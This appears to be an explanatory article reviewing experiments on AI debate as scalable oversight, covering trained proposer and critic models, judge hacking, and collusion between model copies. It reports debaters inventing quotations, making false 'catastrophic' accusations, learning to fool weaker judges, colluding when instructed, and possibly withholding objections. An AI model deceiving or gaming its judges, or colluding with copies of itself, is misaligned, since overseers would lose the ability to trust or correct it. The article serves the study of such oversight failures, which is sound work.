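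The team doesn't mind if Bob lies, as long as his attacks make Alice's solutions better, since users would see only her first answer. In the post, they compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not he believes it. This division of labour is reasonable, and a medieval opponent played much the same role. But the researchers found Bob writing in capitals and insisting that the judge had to rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic" flaw, and they admit that this "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

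### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

The experimenters then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability fell fastest without Bob, more slowly with him, and most slowly when Alice could also rebut his critique. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the normal judge with only a critique. In a preliminary test with the normal judge, a rebuttal had shown no benefit.

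But the debaters' conduct became worse. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Alice used her extra turn to accuse him in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw this exchange than when it saw only the critique. Software that checks quotations, as in the experiments with hidden stories, could have stopped Bob from inventing them, and the researchers could add it without making the judge more capable.

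In further runs, the experimenters told Alice to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. At first she obeyed, though one solution included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she soon learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, with or without Bob. Debate then kept the judge reliable for longer, as before.

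Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction once following it lowers its reward. But a model that had learned a harmful goal during earlier training might give correct answers in debates because those answers win, and still pursue the goal elsewhere.

### Two other attempts to train debaters

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had already shown in 2024 that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model before self-play. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

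They also tested how much the debaters gained from answering each other:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge hearing both sides. Showing the judge two consultants' arguments side by side was nearly as good as a debate, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. These results raise doubts about the original proposal, which relies on one debater exposing the other's lies.

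Training mainly improved the debaters' use of evidence. After training, they quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skills also transferred better to a different judge. The correlation between win rates with the training judge and win rates with the other judge was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more about the training judge's particular weaknesses.

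The comparison with Kenton and colleagues' experiment is loose. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, whereas Alice could choose any answer. Their judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4 Turbo, was probably more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Refutation may matter more in mathematics, where somebody has to find the mistake, than in debates where a quotation can supply the missing evidence.

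A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, was much closer to theirs. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to problems from MATH, an older set of competition problems. With a weaker judge, the proposer became more accurate than without a critic, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to praise the solution in the first and attack it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply.

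Accuracy rose even as the judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still approves right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge has become so harsh that it approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training can favour them. This would stop working if the critic made the judge reject both kinds equally often.

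Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the experiments to the problems used. They think the other team restricted the Qwen model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) because the model could already solve most of MATH and the judge could assess the answers. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, and Alice had more room to improve. But their critic also dominated the debate until they limited its words, so the limit probably explains much of why their judge remained accurate.

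### Does the critic need to learn?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested the critic's contribution without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model scored how likely it would be to approve the solution.

The researchers imitated training by drawing n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one that the judge liked best. If a solution ranks r out of N, where N is the best, the probability of keeping it is

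(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. Increasing n therefore puts more pressure on Alice to win. The researchers could separately put pressure on Bob by keeping the critiques that hurt Alice most.

The main experiments used 28 problems, made up of programming tasks, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Selecting more damaging critiques had no significant further effect. Adding a rebuttal improved the results for programming and puzzles but made the Lean results worse.

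An invented example shows why a better critic might make no difference. These are the judge's scores for two solutions:

| Solution | After an ordinary critique | After the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The better critic weakens the case for the wrong solution more, but Alice would choose the right one anyway. Optimising Bob helps only when a wrong solution would still rank first after ordinary critiques. Arcadia Alignment says its problems may have been too easy for this to happen often.

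Kenton and colleagues, however, consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, because in their preliminary runs critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. The two results could both be right. Arcadia Alignment selected among solutions that Sonnet could already write, one problem at a time, whereas training can teach Alice a trick that works against an unchanging critic on many problems.

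Some evidence suggests that such tricks spread easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the ability to please the judge carried over fairly well. They suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might become predictable, like a fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment's method couldn't test this. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw.

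### The judge's skill and the capability gap

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking becomes worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Their experiment with the weakened judge fits this claim, but removing the judge's reasoning both reduced its skill and widened the gap between it and the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two effects by training different models against different judges.

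The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and solved school arithmetic problems. They faced the judges alone, without debate. Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled as

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share at the start. One judge went from accepting 22% of wrong answers to 54%, so training had fooled it on about 41% of the wrong answers that it would originally have rejected.

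In one comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was paired with a judge 6.3 times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge 4.9 times its size. The smaller model fooled its judge on half of those answers about three and a half times sooner, even though that judge had the larger relative advantage. The size gap alone therefore did not determine how fast judges were fooled. The other judge was larger and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

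Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were more skilled at the start tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. The judge's size was also an unreliable guide, since judges with seven or eight billion parameters from different developers ended up anywhere from 37% to 85% fooled. Even the strong judge accepted a solution that ended with the false sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

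Almost all of this evidence comes from judges at least as large as the models they judged, which is the opposite of the situation with superhuman debaters. It still suggests that a developer should test a judge's skill directly rather than infer it from the judge's size relative to the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that when a critic is present, its advantage over the judge at recognising correct solutions may matter more.

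### Equal skill and shared blind spots

Shared weights make Alice and Bob nearly equal in general ability, but Bob still has an advantage from moving second. One network also has to learn both roles, and Kenton and colleagues warn that learning one may interfere with learning the other. Separate networks would avoid this but need twice the memory.

Debaters that share weights also share misunderstandings. If Alice makes a slip that the model would make in only 5% of attempts, a fresh copy has a good chance of noticing it. But if she relies on a false rule that the model applies in 95% of attempts, Bob will usually apply it too. Training could make his rare challenges to the rule more common if they won over the judge, but it has nothing to reward if no copy ever challenges the rule.

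There is little direct evidence from debate. Under the weakened judge, almost all of Bob's valid critiques were about mistakes Alice had made in copying something down. A copy of Alice with the same misunderstandings could still catch those mistakes, but they may also have been the only ones this judge could check. Bob classified solutions successfully when he had the true answers to learn from, so he could detect at least some of Alice's mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes one mathematics problem on which five copies of a small Qwen model discussed their answers and more of them ended up wrong. The wrong answers had longer explanations, which may have persuaded the other copies. This is weak evidence about debate, though, because it comes from a single problem and the copies were cooperating.

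The board game Go shows more clearly that self-play can leave a serious weakness. The program KataGo reached superhuman strength mainly through self-play. From 2022, researchers trained programs specifically to beat it, and these attackers won most of their games against KataGo even though human amateurs could beat them. KataGo often failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. People then learned the same strategy and beat KataGo too.

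Self-play had not removed this weakness, presumably because copies of KataGo seldom exploited it. A debater could have a similar weakness and still do well against every version of itself. Kenton and colleagues tested Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Alice appeared to improve until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no sign of cycling between strategies. But all those opponents came from the same model. A developer could learn more by freezing Alice and training a different model to find her mistakes on problems with known answers.

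### Whether copies really oppose each other

Opposed rewards are supposed to prevent collusion. If Alice earns r, Bob earns 1 − r, so he loses by helping her. Yet one network plays both roles, and its two rewards always add up to

r + (1 − r) = 1.

Training a network on the debaters' combined score would give it no incentive to argue. The experimenters avoided this by training each turn separately. For example, they kept Alice's solution fixed and had the model write several critiques of it. If these earned 0, 0.25 and 0.5, training could favour the third, even though it lowered Alice's score.

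Opposed rewards work only if the model sometimes writes a good critique. They therefore don't remove Buhl and colleagues' worry that a model might hold back its best objections throughout training.

One of the prompted runs resembled collusion. The experimenters told Alice to give a wrong answer and Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, so he was supposed to defend her mistakes. At first he often overlooked obvious errors or accepted bad mathematics. Training led Alice to solve problems correctly again, which ended the cooperation. Bob continued to invent errors in correct solutions, which his instructions and his reward both encouraged. Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates with the weakened judge, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

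Those copies cooperated because somebody had told them to. A model with a goal of its own might have a stronger reason to cooperate with its copies, since they would share the goal. The DeepMind team therefore treats training and later supervision differently. It expects debate to discourage collusion if training starts with a model that isn't yet seriously misaligned. If a model is already misaligned, two copies could easily work together to deceive the judge, and the debate would give no reliable warning.

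### From competition mathematics to superhuman systems

Kenton and colleagues list several ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising superhuman AI:

- The judge and the debaters are similar models with similar training data. People judging a superhuman system might make quite different kinds of mistakes.
- The mathematics problems have answers that the researchers can check. On questions about values, or questions with no clear answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is plausible or flattering.
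- The judge rules only on the final answer. Alice can be right for bad reasons, and a judge who finds a flaw in her reasoning may still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer is wrong.

The third difference removes the advantage of reducing a dispute to one small step, so it could make debate look worse than it is. The first difference may matter less if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as the team expects. People would then write the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol, but wouldn't judge individual debates.

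The capability gap between the judge and Alice was also modest. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-back problems itself, compared with Alice's peak of 74.7%, so it could often check her answer by working out the problem. A person judging a debate between superhuman systems might not be able to do that for any of the questions that matter.

Kenton and colleagues regard questions without checkable answers as the most important next test. To measure progress on them, they suggest holding back a more powerful AI judge and treating its verdicts as a substitute for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution, though its experiments didn't use debate. Models trained against judges that reason before ruling also scored well with a stronger judge held back for evaluation, but they did so by learning to write misleading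 answers that fooled both judges. The same answers scored well on a widely used benchmark.
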